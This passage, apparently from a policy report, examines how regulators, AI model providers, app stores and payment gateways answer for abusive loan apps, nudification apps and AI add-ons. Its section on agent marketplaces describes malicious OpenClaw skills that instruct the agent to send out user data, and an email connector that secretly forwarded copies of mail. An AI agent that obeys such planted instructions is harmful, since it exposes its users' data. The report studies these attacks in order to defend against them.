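Another finance company, Rajkot Investment Trust, allegedly kept Rs 200 million that its partner Skyline, a Chinese-run company, had sent it to lend through apps. After police arrested Skyline's directors, Rajkot neither lent the money nor returned it, according to the Enforcement Directorate (2024), but moved it through the accounts of related people and companies and withdrew some in cash. The investigation grew out of 118 police cases in the state of Telangana against 242 loan apps, some with no licence and others using the licences of dormant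 companies.

### What the central bank requires of lenders

India's central bank issued guidelines on digital lending on 2 September 2022 and replaced them with consolidated Directions on 8 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *Rewriting the Rules of Digital Lending*. Under the Directions, a lender remains "fully responsible and liable for all acts and omissions" of its agents, the companies that find borrowers, help assess them or collect from them (Reserve Bank of India (2025)). In November 2025 the central bank moved the rules for finance companies into separate Directions, last updated in July 2026, and kept the liability rule almost word for word.

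The money has to move directly between the lender's bank account and the borrower's, without the agent holding it at any point. The lender must pay the agent's fees instead of letting the agent charge the borrower. There are a few exceptions, such as loans paid straight to a seller and cash collected from people in default, which the lender must record the same day. This rule would have better protected Sudha, the borrower whose part payments through links were never credited to her account. Her payments would have gone to the lender, which would have had a record of them and no excuse for demanding them again.

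The Directions also deal with other parts of the loan:

- The lender must investigate an agent's past conduct before hiring it and review its behaviour periodically.
- It must tell a borrower in default who the recovery agent is before that agent makes contact.
- It may not raise a credit limit unless the borrower explicitly asks, which rules out the automatic "unlocking" that drew some borrowers into bigger debts.
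- A borrower must have at least one day to cancel by repaying the principal and a proportionate charge, though the lender may keep a reasonable processing fee.

When a lender reports its apps for the central bank's public list, its chief compliance officer or another designated official must certify that the apps follow the rules. The central bank can then hold a named official responsible if the certificate is false.

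Since 2023 the central bank has also capped loss guarantees at 5% of the loans they cover. In the example above, the operator could now cover only Rs 5 million of the Rs 20 million in losses, and the finance company would bear the other Rs 15 million. The cap may do more than the liability rule to make lenders careful, because they lose money on bad loans even if no regulator investigates.

An inspector can use contracts and bank statements to check compliance with the payment rule and the cap. The liability rule is harder to enforce, because someone first has to connect a threatening call to an agent and the agent to a lender. It also deters only lenders that want to keep their licences, so it may have no effect on a dormant company whose owners have already taken their commission.

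### What happened to lenders that broke the rules

The central bank began cancelling licences over app lending before the 2022 guidelines, using older rules on outsourcing and fair treatment. Early that year it cancelled the registration of P C Financial Services, which lent mainly through an app called Cashbean, as Outlook Business' *Reserve Bank of India (RBI) Cancels Registration of P C Financial Services* reported. In May it cancelled five more lenders' registrations over lending through third-party apps, according to The Wire's *RBI Cancels Registration of 5 NBFCs for Violation of Lending Norms*.

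The central bank cancelled the registrations of Kudos Finance and Credit Gate in February 2023. It said they had charged excessive interest and harassed borrowers, according to Inc42's *RBI Annuls Registration Certificates Of NBFCs Kudos Finance & Credit Gate*. The Enforcement Directorate had already frozen Rs 723 million belonging to Kudos and its partners by July 2022, so Kudos kept its registration for at least half a year after another state agency had treated its business as criminal.

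Later notices focused on outsourcing. In 2024 the Reserve Bank of India cancelled Star Finserv's registration for leaving credit decisions to the company behind the Progcap app and giving it full access to customer data. The notice did not allege harassment. N.Y. Leasing, a Delhi company registered in 1998, had let the operator of Shine Loan and Curry Cash find and vet customers, pay out the loans and collect the repayments, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Reserve Bank cancels Certificate of Registration of M/s N.Y.Leasing Private Limited* (2025). In September 2025 the central bank cancelled the registration of Datta Finance, whose apps included KinCash and DoLoan, also for breaking the outsourcing rules (Outlook Business' *RBI Cancels Registration Certificate of Datta Finance and Trading*).

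Punishing outsourcing makes sense because it is easier to prove than harassment. Harassment happens in private calls from numbers that are hard to trace, while a finance company that has outsourced its whole business leaves contracts, payment records and probably an empty office. The central bank could show that N.Y. Leasing had stopped acting as a lender without having to find any victims.

Cancellation can also harm borrowers. Nishith Desai Associates' *From Registration to Revocation* (2026), a note by an Indian law firm, explains that a company that loses its registration can't make new loans, but its existing loans remain enforceable. Its complaints department may disappear, and no central body takes over its borrowers' complaints. A borrower could therefore owe money to a company that no longer answers to the central bank, and still get calls from the same agents. The central bank could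 reduce this risk by requiring the company to transfer its loans to another licensed lender, which would then be responsible for collecting them.

The Reserve Bank of India can also impose a milder penalty, a temporary ban on new loans. In October 2024 it banned four finance companies from making new loans, citing excessive interest among other faults, and it lifted all four bans by early January 2025. A temporary ban works well on a company with a real lending business, which loses money every week it can't make new loans, but it would have little effect on a company that only rents out its name.

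In 2026 the central bank announced 150 cancellations of finance companies' registrations in May, then 135 in June, according to Open Magazine's *RBI Cancels Licences of 135 NBFCs*, and another 49 in November, according to IANS's *RBI cancels Certificates of Registration of 49 NBFCs* (2026). These 334 cancellations are not a count of lenders behind abusive apps, since the central bank gave no company-level reasons for the May round, and Nishith Desai Associates suggest that many of those companies may have been dormant or failed to file reports. Even cancelling dormant companies' registrations leaves app operators with fewer licences to rent. An ordinary finance company must now have at least Rs 100 million of its own funds, five times the figure Saha reported, so replacing a cancelled company also costs more.

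### Operators with no lender behind them

The central bank's rules bind banks and finance companies, but not an operator that lends its own money without a licensed partner. The working group had found in 2021 that most loan apps had no link to any lender the central bank regulated, and most of the complaints it received were about such apps. Making lenders answerable therefore dealt with the part of the market that was easier to supervise.

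The companies Toucolor and Truekindle show how an operator could lend without a licence. Their Chinese owners made two employees sign papers as directors and ran the business themselves, according to the Enforcement Directorate (2024). The companies lent Rs 492 million and deducted 20 to 30% from each loan. To collect, they posted borrowers' photos with defamatory comments in WhatsApp groups of the borrowers' contacts, and threatened to put fake obscene pictures of the borrowers on social media. There was no finance company for the central bank to punish, so the case depended on investigators finding the owners. They arrested two of them in November 2024, about four years after the companies were set up.

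The Indian government proposed to close this gap in December 2024 with a draft bill to ban lending by anyone neither authorised by a regulator nor registered under any law. Offenders could face up to ten years in prison. In June 2025 consultation was still going on, and Sahu (2025) reported in the Financial Express that the bill might miss the next session of parliament. When members of parliament asked about illegal loan apps in March 2026, the junior finance minister, Pankaj Chaudhary, listed the central bank's rules, its app directory and the government's power to block apps, but did not mention the bill. They also asked how much money the apps had taken and how many cases police had registered in each of the last five years, but he gave no figures and replied that policing was a matter for the states (Ministry of Finance's *Growing Menace of Illegal Loan Apps* (2026)).

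### How model providers control their customers

An app that runs on a provider's model sends each user message to the provider's computers, which return a reply. The provider can stop the app from working by cancelling the developer's account.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies apply to developers as well as to people who use the companies' own chatbots. They forbid harassment, fraud, sexual content involving minors and sexual images of people made without their consent. OpenAI's 2023 policies also listed payday lending as a forbidden use.

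A toy bear called Kumma tested these conditions in November 2025. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that the bear, which ran on an OpenAI model, would tell a child where to find matches and would discuss sexual fetishes. OpenAI suspended the toy's maker, FoloToy, which took the bear off sale. Within weeks FoloToy was selling it again, with newer OpenAI models offered in its settings. Outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access or the company had found another route. OpenAI acted quickly, but only after PIRG had done the testing, and it did not have to publish its reasons or its conditions for restoring access. India's central bank at least names the lenders and apps it acts against.

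Providers have also started to check who their customers are. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that want its most advanced models, including the image model it released that month. Someone at the organisation must show a government identity document, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit makes it harder to sell verified accounts in bulk, though an operator can still pay different people to verify. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. The Indian cases suggest this rule would be easy to evade, since Toucolor's owners had Indian directors.

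The providers' reports on account bans are mostly about criminals and governments. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude model to extort money from at least 17 organisations. Another case in the same report is closer to an abusive loan app. A Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users helped romance scammers write persuasive messages. Providers can therefore find some abuse in their own records, but they choose which cases to publish, so nobody can calculate what share of harmful customers they catch.

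Banned customers also come back. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Other people steal a legitimate customer's access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services and resold the access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Identity checks didn't prevent this because the stolen accounts belonged to customers who had passed them.

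### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act places less responsibility on the supplier than India's lending rules do. It distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the company that builds an application on it. Since August 2025, a model provider has been required to document the model, publish a summary of its training data, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

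The company that builds an AI application is the provider of that AI system and must make sure it follows the law. If it makes a companion chatbot, it must tell users they are talking to an AI. The nudification ban also applies to AI systems, so it seems to reach the app's maker before the maker of the model inside it. A developer who retrains a model can become that model's provider too, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, which almost no small app developer will reach.

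This division suits an honest market, in which the model provider knows about the model and the developer knows about the users. It works less well when the developer is a company that vanishes after two months. The Act does not require a provider to check every customer's identity or to cut off a developer whose application breaks the law. The central bank faced the same problem with loan apps. It often could not find the lenders' agents, so it made the lenders, which it could find, responsible for them.

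### What a provider cannot see or switch off

A lender can follow a loan from start to finish because the money leaves its account and comes back, but an AI provider receives requests from an app, usually without knowing who the user is. If a 13-year-old and a 40-year-old type the same message into a companion app, the provider receives the same text. The app may also send only part of a conversation, or break a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces.

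As a partial remedy, OpenAI lets developers attach a scrambled identifier to each user's requests, so that it can notice when one person keeps breaking the rules without learning who that person is. Providers could require these identifiers from every companion app, along with a marker showing whether the app has established that the user is an adult. An abusive developer could still send false markers, so providers would also have to test the apps from time to time.

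Developers can also put another company between themselves and the provider. Many rent models through cloud services, which resell several providers' models under one account. Amazon says its Bedrock service does not share customers' messages with the models' makers. In that case, only the cloud company knows the customer, so any duty to check customers should fall on the company that holds the account. Developers can also change providers easily. An Indian operator that lost its lender had to negotiate with another, but a developer may only need to change a few lines of code. A ban by one provider would therefore be more effective if other providers were told about it.

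The maker of an open-weight model has no account to cancel and may never learn that the app exists. Its licence can forbid abuse, but it can't switch off a copy of the model. The AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw a model, which would remove it from official download pages, but every existing copy would keep working. Open-weight models suit nudification apps well because image models small enough to run cheaply can produce the pictures, and anyone can retrain them to remove their safeguards.

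Such apps still buy other services. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudification websites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that companies renting out computing power should check their customers as banks do, but they were concerned with the training of very powerful models. A nudification app uses far too little computing power to be noticed that way, so a hosting company would need a complaint or a list of banned sites before it could act.

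### Should providers answer for their customers?

A provider that runs an AI model on its own computers takes part in every reply and can refuse to give the next one. This weakens the objection that a model is a general tool and that lawmakers should instead regulate what people make with it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued this in 2024 against SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most powerful models that the governor later vetoed. He compared models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb and which nobody can make safe in every product. The comparison fits open-weight models much better, because their developers lose control of them on release, as a motor's maker does at the sale.

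A stronger objection to full liability is that AI providers have far more customers. An Indian finance company may work with a handful of apps, while OpenAI said in October 2025 that 4 million developers had built with its tools. If OpenAI were fully liable for all of them, as an Indian lender is for its agents, it would probably refuse most small developers or charge them for the risk, and a student with a good idea would lose access while the largest companies kept it. Full liability would also push providers to read far more of users' private conversations than they do now.

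A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The provider would verify the identity of customers who build companion apps or tools that edit pictures of people, and record a contact for each customer who can receive a legal order. When a regulator or a credible tester reported a harmful app, the provider would have to investigate within a few days, preserve the records and, if the report was right, cut off the developer and tell other providers. If it ignored the report, it would be liable for the harm that followed. This rule would have required OpenAI to respond to the findings about the bear much as it did, but also to explain how FoloToy could return.

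Careful checks would certainly drive some bad developers to open-weight models, as providers could fairly point out. The Indian rules have the same weakness, since an operator refused by every finance company can lend without one. But switching would make their work harder. The developer of an abusive companion chatbot would have to rent computers, run the model, and either replace any safeguards the provider had supplied or leave them out and become easier for testers to catch. The duty would not affect a nudification app that already runs on an open-weight model, so enforcers would have to turn to the companies that still deal with it.

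## Removing apps from app stores

Most operators of abusive loan apps and nudification apps want a place in Google's or Apple's store, even when the loan app has no licensed lender behind it or the nudification app runs on an open-weight model that nobody can switch off. A takedown stops new installs, but it doesn't delete the app from phones that already have it or recover contact lists that the operator has copied. Takedowns therefore do the most good when they come early.

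### From order to removal

The Philippine National Privacy Commission could order a lender to stop using its borrowers' data, but the lender's app would stay on Google Play until Google acted too. When the commission ordered the companies behind JuanHand, Lemon Loan, CashJeep and Pesopop to stop, it sent each a separate order and gave Google copies so that it would remove the apps, according to the commission's *Google takes down apps on orders of NPC*. Google removed all four. The commission also opened a channel to Google's regional office so that Google could carry out its orders immediately.

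Google did not have to judge whether a lender had broken Philippine law, because the regulator had already done so. But the takedown had to wait for the regulator, and by then people had downloaded the four apps more than 2.1 million times.

In India, orders to remove apps come from the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), a Home Ministry agency with a unit that identifies malicious apps. On 30 March 2026 it told Google to remove six loan apps within 36 hours, The Week reported. On 21 July it ordered the removal of five more within three hours, according to The Week's *Quick loans, hidden trap* (2026). It named another six on 7 August and three on 19 August. Google complied with the last notice, which also set a three-hour limit, according to Free Press Journal's *I4C Orders Google To Remove 3 Malicious Loan Apps Over Data Theft*. The four notices covered 20 apps in less than five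 months.

The deadlines have force because a company that ignores an official notice can lose its protection under Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which shields companies from liability for other people's content that they carry. Outlook Business' *I4C widens crackdown on fraudulent loan apps* reported that I4C used this section for its 19 August notice. Google therefore had a stronger reason to act on the notice than on a borrower's complaint.

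Evidence from the social network X suggests that this kind of legal threat makes a large difference. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which X removed nothing within three weeks of reports of nonconsensual sexual content, but quickly removed content reported for copyright violations. American copyright law, like Section 79, protects a platform only if it responds to valid notices. No similar federal rule covered sexual images at the time.

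Under the March notice, Google also had to disable the apps without disturbing the evidence. The developer's account details, upload records and advertising payments may be the best clues to who runs an app, and police could lose them if Google deleted everything.

### How India removed thousands of apps

Google's early removals depended on complaints. In January 2021 it removed the flagged apps that broke its rules and asked the developers of the other flagged apps to show that they complied with local law. Suzanne Frey, a Google vice president, wrote in *Protecting against harmful financial services products* (2021) that Google would remove, without further notice, any app whose developer failed to do so.

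Google soon removed far more apps. *Illegal Loan Apps* (2024), a written answer from the Ministry of Finance to India's parliament, reports that Google reviewed between 3,500 and 4,000 Indian loan apps from April 2021 to July 2022 and suspended or removed over 2,500 of them, or 63 to 71%. It also reports that Google removed over 2,200 more between September 2022 and August 2023. Google's own figure of over 2,000 removals between January and August 2022, which Lele reported, mostly covers the same apps as the ministry's first total, so adding the two would count many apps twice.

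The ministry's two totals add up to about 4,700 removals, more than four times the number of loan apps that the central bank's working group had counted in early 2021. The group probably missed much of the market, and operators probably kept uploading new apps as Google removed old ones. The totals also include apps that may never have harassed anyone. Google's reasons for the 2022 removals included breaking its terms, misrepresenting information and "questionable offline behaviour", according to Outlook Business' *Google Removes Over 2,000 Loan Apps From India Play Store Since Jan*. The last reason shows that Google could punish conduct outside an app once it had heard about it.

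Complaints still left Google with a long list of unfamiliar companies and no easy way to tell which were legal. Google's Saikat Mitra said in August 2022 that the problem was easier to solve in Indonesia because the government there certified apps. India's central bank soon provided something similar, sending the technology ministry a list of 442 apps used by its licensed lenders in a letter that October and an email the following January. The government passed the list to Google.

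Google also changed what developers had to prove. By the time of the ministry's answer, it allowed only loan apps that were published by a licensed lender or worked with one, though at first a developer could simply declare that its app met this rule. Since January 2026, a loan app in the Indian store has also had to be on the central bank's public list. Google's rules differ in other countries. In Thailand, a loan app's listing must now show the lender, the maximum interest rate and all fees (Google's *Policy announcement* (2026)).

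Requiring proof before listing an app is better than removing it after complaints because any delay then holds back the developer. An abusive app could previously keep lending while Google investigated, but now an app can't start lending until its developer has shown who is behind it.

### How abusive apps still got in

All 20 apps in I4C's 2026 notices were in Google's store after the deadline for joining the central bank's list. The reports of the notices don't explain how the apps got there, but their names offer some clues.

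Google applies its loan rules to apps it knows offer loans, and it relies heavily on developers to declare this. Some of the apps may have claimed to do something else. Money Score Monitor sounds like a tool for checking a credit score. *Hisab* is a Hindi word for an account or calculation, and one of the March apps had the package name com.lakhvad.ankganit.app, which includes the Hindi word for arithmetic. *Malicious Loan App Harvesting User Data Was Removed from the Google Play* (Apostol, 2025) reports that an earlier app, Finance Simplified, posed as a money-management tool and had over 100,000 downloads before it left the store. It took users' contacts, call logs, messages and photos, which its operators used for blackmail.

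That explanation does not work for LoanOrbit or Nexus Loan, whose names make it clear that they offer loans. Either Google failed to check them against the central bank's list, or a licensed lender had added them to it, which would be more worrying.

I4C also said that operators promoted the apps through adverts on Google Play. Outlook Business' *I4C flags six loan apps for harvesting user data* quotes this accusation from the 7 August notice, and the other reports describe similar ones. If the accusation is right, Google accepted money to promote apps that it then had to remove. Selling the adverts should have given it a second chance to catch them. Google could automatically compare an app's declared purpose with its adverts to find, for example, a declared calculator that advertises "instant cash".

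Google blocked over 1.75 million bad apps from its store in 2025 and banned 80,000 developer accounts, according to Android Authority's *Android security gets aggressive as Google bans thousands of developers* (2026). With so many attempts, even a small failure rate lets many bad apps through. If those 1.75 million were 99.9% of the harmful apps that developers submitted, about 1,750 others would have reached the public.

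### Why finding an app sooner matters more than removing it faster

India's change from a 36-hour deadline to a three-hour one sounds like a big improvement. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how little it may achieve by itself. Suppose that 5,000 people install an abusive app every day and that nobody identifies it for 60 days. I4C then sends a notice, and Google removes the app 36 hours later, which is 1.5 days:

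5,000 × (60 + 1.5) = 307,500 people

If Google removes the app in three hours instead, the total falls by only about 2%, to 300,625. If I4C finds it after 30 days and still gives Google 36 hours, the total falls by about half, to 157,500.

| Days before anyone identifies the app (invented) | People reached if removal takes 36 hours | People reached if removal takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 307,500 | 300,625 |
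| 30 | 157,500 | 150,625 |
| 2 | 17,500 | 10,625 |

At this rate of installation, the shorter deadline keeps 6,875 people from installing the app, however long detection takes. That is a small part of the harm unless detection is fast, so a regulator should try to speed up detection before it argues with Google over hours. Slow paperwork would also add to the harm. If I4C identified the app on day 60 but took another week to approve the notice, 35,000 more people would install it.

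Sixty days is a plausible guess, since at 5,000 downloads a day the average app in the Philippine orders would have needed 105 days to reach its total. But real apps don't gain users at a steady rate, and a heavily advertised app might reach most of its victims in a few days.

The calculation also counts only the people who install an app before its removal. Someone who installed a loan app on day 10 may face threats on day 20, and removing the app on day 61 would not prevent them. Google and Apple would prevent more harm by retesting new apps in their first weeks, searching their own reviews for complaints and checking the adverts that attract users.

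### What happened to the nudification apps

Apple and Google removed many nudification apps in 2026, mostly after others had found them. The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* prompted the first removals in January. Google removed 31 of the 55 apps the group had found in its store, some within hours of telling CNBC that it had suspended several. Apple said it had removed 28 of the 47 found in its store, though the group counted 27.

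In April, the Tech Transparency Project searched for nudify apps and found 18 in Apple's store and 20 in Google's. Search terms that the stores suggested led to up to nine more in Apple's and two in Google's. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to the group's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. In June, Indicator reported that the companies had removed 43 apps it had flagged.

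Some apps stayed because their developers changed them. When the Tech Transparency Project retested three apps from its January list, DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, none would still make a woman fully nude, but they would still put her in a bikini. The Polish developer of AI Dress Up released a stricter Android version on the same day that it answered the group's questions. For a general image tool with honest users, ordering the developer to fix the fault by a set date and then retesting the app is probably a better first step than removal. That approach doesn't suit an app whose template promises to "help you take off your clothes", because there is no honest version to restore.

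The Tech Transparency Project thinks bikini images break Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people, but the companies disagree. The maker of Kindroid, a companion app that agreed to show a custom companion in a bikini after refusing to show her topless, said that swimwear was not sexual content "under any standard definition". The lawyer for Reface, a face-swapping app with bikini templates, said Google had investigated the app and found it fully compliant. A bikini picture of a real woman, made without her consent, can humiliate her, but it may fall outside the EU's ban, which covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. The stores can set a stricter rule than the law, but they would need to word it precisely and apply it to popular apps as well as obscure ones.

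By October both stores were blocking searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". The Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with parental controls and two without, and searched for 14 terms, including milder ones such as "AI try on". The accounts could reach 135 nudification apps, according to its report *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), so blocking a few words had not hidden the apps. The result doesn't show that the number had risen since April, because the new test used twice as many search terms and checked 15 results for each instead of ten.

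Parental controls failed because the stores' age ratings depend on what developers say about their apps. Google had earlier said that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, set the ratings in its store. But the coalition relies on developers' answers to a questionnaire, so a dishonest developer can still get a child-friendly rating.

The apps that the companies removed from their stores kept working on test phones that already had them. Google's Play Protect system can disable or delete harmful apps on Android phones. Google would have to be careful with loan apps, since a borrower may need the app to see what she owes or prove what she has paid. Nobody needs a nudification app for anything similar, so Google could disable it on every Android phone on the day it removes the app from its store.

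Removal also does little about people who never used the stores. More than half of 557 American teenagers in a George Mason University survey said they had used nudification tools to make at least one image of themselves or somebody else. The survey's leader said many already knew how to reach the tools through websites or messaging apps, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). Loan apps could also bypass the stores through sideloading.

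### Apps that change after approval

In November 2026 the non-profit group AI Forensics described a network of apps that showed different features to different users. One app on Google Play offered to edit hairstyles and outfits, and people who installed it directly from the store got those features. People who arrived through an advert on one of Meta's platforms could instead get a web page inside the app with tools for making sexual images. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that the apps contacted a server that controlled whether the hidden tools were unlocked. Other apps in the network posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet photo editors.

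The researchers collected 444 app records from the configuration of connected websites, but on 11 September only 27 of the apps were still in Google's store and 21 in Apple's, 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. Gangwar therefore overstates what a user could find at any one time by describing over 400 such apps and websites as freely available in the two stores. AI Forensics found far more adverts than apps, with more than 84,000 since January matching the network's pattern.

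Apple said that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them", and that the developers later changed the website the apps loaded their content from. It removed 19 of them after the magazine Wired supplied the web addresses. Google had removed most of those in its store before Wired asked. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets linked to the addresses, and had barred 209 apps from advertising.

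Apple's defence is much like Mitra's explanation for the loan apps, since in both cases the reviewer did not see the harmful part. It fairly explains why the first review failed. But Apple could have found the hidden tools later by doing what the researchers did, because Meta's advert library is public. A reviewer could search it for adverts that lead to the store, follow them on an ordinary phone and compare the result with the version Apple approved.

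On 16 October Apple tightened its rules against hidden features and explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery". The Tech Transparency Project had asked it to comment on the October findings three days earlier. The new wording makes removals easier to justify, but Apple still has to detect the change in an app first.

### Grok and the problem of a popular app

In January, the app stores removed small developers' apps within hours but kept X, even though its users had been prompting Grok to undress women and some children in images. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok over the images. In the United States, three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups urged Apple and Google to remove both X and the separate Grok app, but the companies kept both.

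X limited the image feature to paying subscribers and later said it would stop Grok from putting people into bikinis and other revealing clothes. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the app refused to undress women in uploaded photos. The stores' critics got part of what they wanted without a removal. It's hard to tell how much the threat of removal contributed, because regulators were investigating at the same time.

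Apple and Google had a better reason to hesitate over removing X than over removing an unknown face-swapping app, because removing X would have cut off new users who wanted to read the news or talk to friends and had never used the image tool. The separate Grok app was easier to replace, so the case for suspending it until the feature was fixed was stronger. The stores could have set a public deadline for fixing both apps and retested them when it expired. Otherwise, they enforce their rules more strictly against a developer in Jakarta or Yerevan than against one owned by Elon Musk.

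Fixing the Grok app did not fix every app that used Grok's model. In April the Tech Transparency Project tested Uncensored AI - No Filter Chat, which sent users' pictures to Grok's maker, xAI, and the app altered a picture of a woman to show her topless. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita, said he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened the filter, gave the app a blander name and raised its age rating from 16 to 18, but kept using Grok. A store that finds such a fault should ask which other apps use the same model and test them too.

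### Do the stores profit too much to act?

Apple and Google take a commission of up to 30% on in-app purchases, including subscriptions. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that this income and advertising revenue may explain why the companies have been less than vigilant. The nudification apps in its April report had earned more than $122 million over their lifetimes, so the two stores' commission could have reached about $36.6 million.

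That is a lot of money from such apps, but it is tiny for these companies. The whole sum would be less than 0.01% of Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year, which were about $416 billion. The 135 apps in the October report had earned $3.9 billion, which would mean a commission of up to $1.17 billion. But they had been downloaded 5.5 billion times, so they must include popular photo and video tools that most people use for other things. The stores have much more to lose by removing those, which may partly explain why they prefer to let developers fix them.

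Google takes no commission when a borrower repays a loan, yet abusive loan apps stayed in its store for years. This suggests that harmful apps stay up more because they are costly and difficult to find than because stores earn commission on them, though Google may have earned something from the loan apps' adverts. The commission still looks bad, and the stores could easily answer the charge that they profit from delay by donating what they earned from every app they remove for nudification to groups that help victims.

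The stores also have reasons to act. Apple partly justifies its control over what people install on iPhones by saying that its reviews keep them safe, and every report of this kind weakens that argument. The legal risk may also grow. In July the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sent the companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). The letters warned of civil penalties and gave the companies 28 days to get in touch, according to *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's story. A 2025 California law allows victims to sue third parties that help produce such images.

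Apple replied that it bans nudification apps, had removed three of those named and was closing their developers' accounts. Google's spokesman, Dan Jackson, has responded to several reports in similar terms, saying that Google investigates violations and takes action when it detects them or someone reports them. Chiu accepted that the companies were cutting ties with some of the apps but said that they had to be proactive. Chiu's argument is stronger, because a few researchers with free accounts and a list of search terms found apps that Apple and Google had missed. The companies could run the same test every week.

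### Marketplaces for agent add-ons

Users of the AI agent OpenClaw can extend it with add-ons called skills, which other people publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is mostly written instructions for the agent, sometimes with code. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. It linked 335 of them to a single campaign. Many of these posed as useful tools and told users to install other software first, which on Macs was a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with an account at least a week old on GitHub, a code-sharing site, could publish a skill.

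ClawHub's first response resembled Google's approach to loan apps in 2021. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's developer, let users report skills, and the site automatically hid any skill with more than three reports. Reporting depends on somebody noticing the harm, and four accounts working together could hide an honest competitor's skill. The project soon added scans by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service that Google owns. These scans work well for skills that contain or download a known malicious program, but they are less likely to catch one that tells the agent, in plain English, to send the user's address book to a stranger.

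A skill is also harder to check than a loan app because it may need no permissions of its own and can often use whatever access the user has already given the agent. The marketplace would learn more by running each skill on a test agent with fake contacts, messages and passwords, and recording what data leaves the computer.

Testing an add-on once would not be enough, because add-ons can change after approval, as the hidden nudification apps did. In September 2025 Koi Security reported on a connector that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. Its developer had published 15 harmless versions on npm, a public library of code, and then added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The developer deleted the connector after the discovery, but copies already installed could keep forwarding mail. An agent could prevent this by checking a list of withdrawn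 add-ons each time it starts and blocking any on the list.

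## Cutting off payments

An app removed from app stores can still reach people through a website or an installation file, but its operator needs to move money. Regulators could therefore also act against the lenders through payment gateways. Nigeria ordered several gateways to stop serving abusive lenders, and Indian investigators searched gateways' offices and seized the lenders' money.

### Why lenders depend on payment companies

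Unlike most online sellers, which only take money in, a lender has to pay it out before collecting it, and the operators of abusive loan apps did both every week or two. Suppose an operator lends Rs 10 million a week, deducts a 20% fee upfront, as Sudha's lenders did, and gets every loan back after seven days. It pays out Rs 8 million and collects Rs 10 million each week. Over a year, Rs 936 million passes through its accounts, though it never needs more than Rs 8 million of its own.

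A gateway could spot this pattern in its own records, without reading any threatening messages, because each small payout comes back a week later as a larger payment from the same person. If the gateway normally holds repayments for two days before passing them on, a freeze would also lock up about Rs 2.9 million, more than a third of the operator's capital.

Indian operators did use the big gateways. By January 2022, the Enforcement Directorate had said that defunct finance companies and Chinese app makers ran their lending through merchant accounts at these gateways, according to Entrackr. A merchant account is an account that a gateway or bank opens for a business so it can take payments.

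### Nigeria's order to the gateways

On 18 August 2022 Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) ordered payment companies, including Flutterwave, Opay, Paystack and Monify, to stop serving lenders that it was investigating or that lacked regulatory approval. Some lenders had used other financial services to get around earlier account freezes, according to the FCCPC's *Further Update* (2022). The commission gave phone networks and hosting companies a similar order. Its guidelines also told payment companies to ask lenders for proof of regulatory approval before serving them, so the companies no longer had to wait for the commission to name bad lenders.

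Six weeks later the commission's head, Babatunde Irukera, said that complaints were at their lowest in two years. By then the commission had locked more than 60 bank accounts and Flutterwave had taken down a dozen apps, according to *FCCPC records lowest complaints on illegal money lenders* (Olisah, 2022). Irukera's only figure for the fall was ambiguous. He said that after the August action "we counted probably less than 25%", which could mean that less than a quarter of the complaints remained or that they had fallen by less than a quarter.

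Irukera also said the decline began in March, when the commission first raided lenders. That was five months before the order to the gateways. Google was removing apps over the same period, so the Nigerian figures can't show how much the payment ban achieved.

A reader's comment two days after the order suggests a gap in it. She wrote under Olisah (2022), *FCCPC bars Flutterwave, Opay, others from providing services to online loan sharks*, that Soko Loan had taken the last 138 naira from her bank account at midnight, though the app showed that she owed nothing. Soko Loan belongs to one of the lenders the commission had acted against. Nobody seems to have checked her story, and the debit may have come before the order. But a lender that holds a borrower's card details can keep taking money as long as any payment company processes its requests. An order to drop a lender should also require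 gateways to cancel the card authorisations they have stored for it.

In July 2023 the commission struck some approved lenders off its register and barred gateways from serving them. The FCCPC's *Registration of Digital Money Lenders* (2023) reported soon afterwards that some lenders were distributing their apps as installation files to avoid Google's store. This did not get them around the payment ban, because they still needed another company to send and collect money.

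### India's searches and seizures

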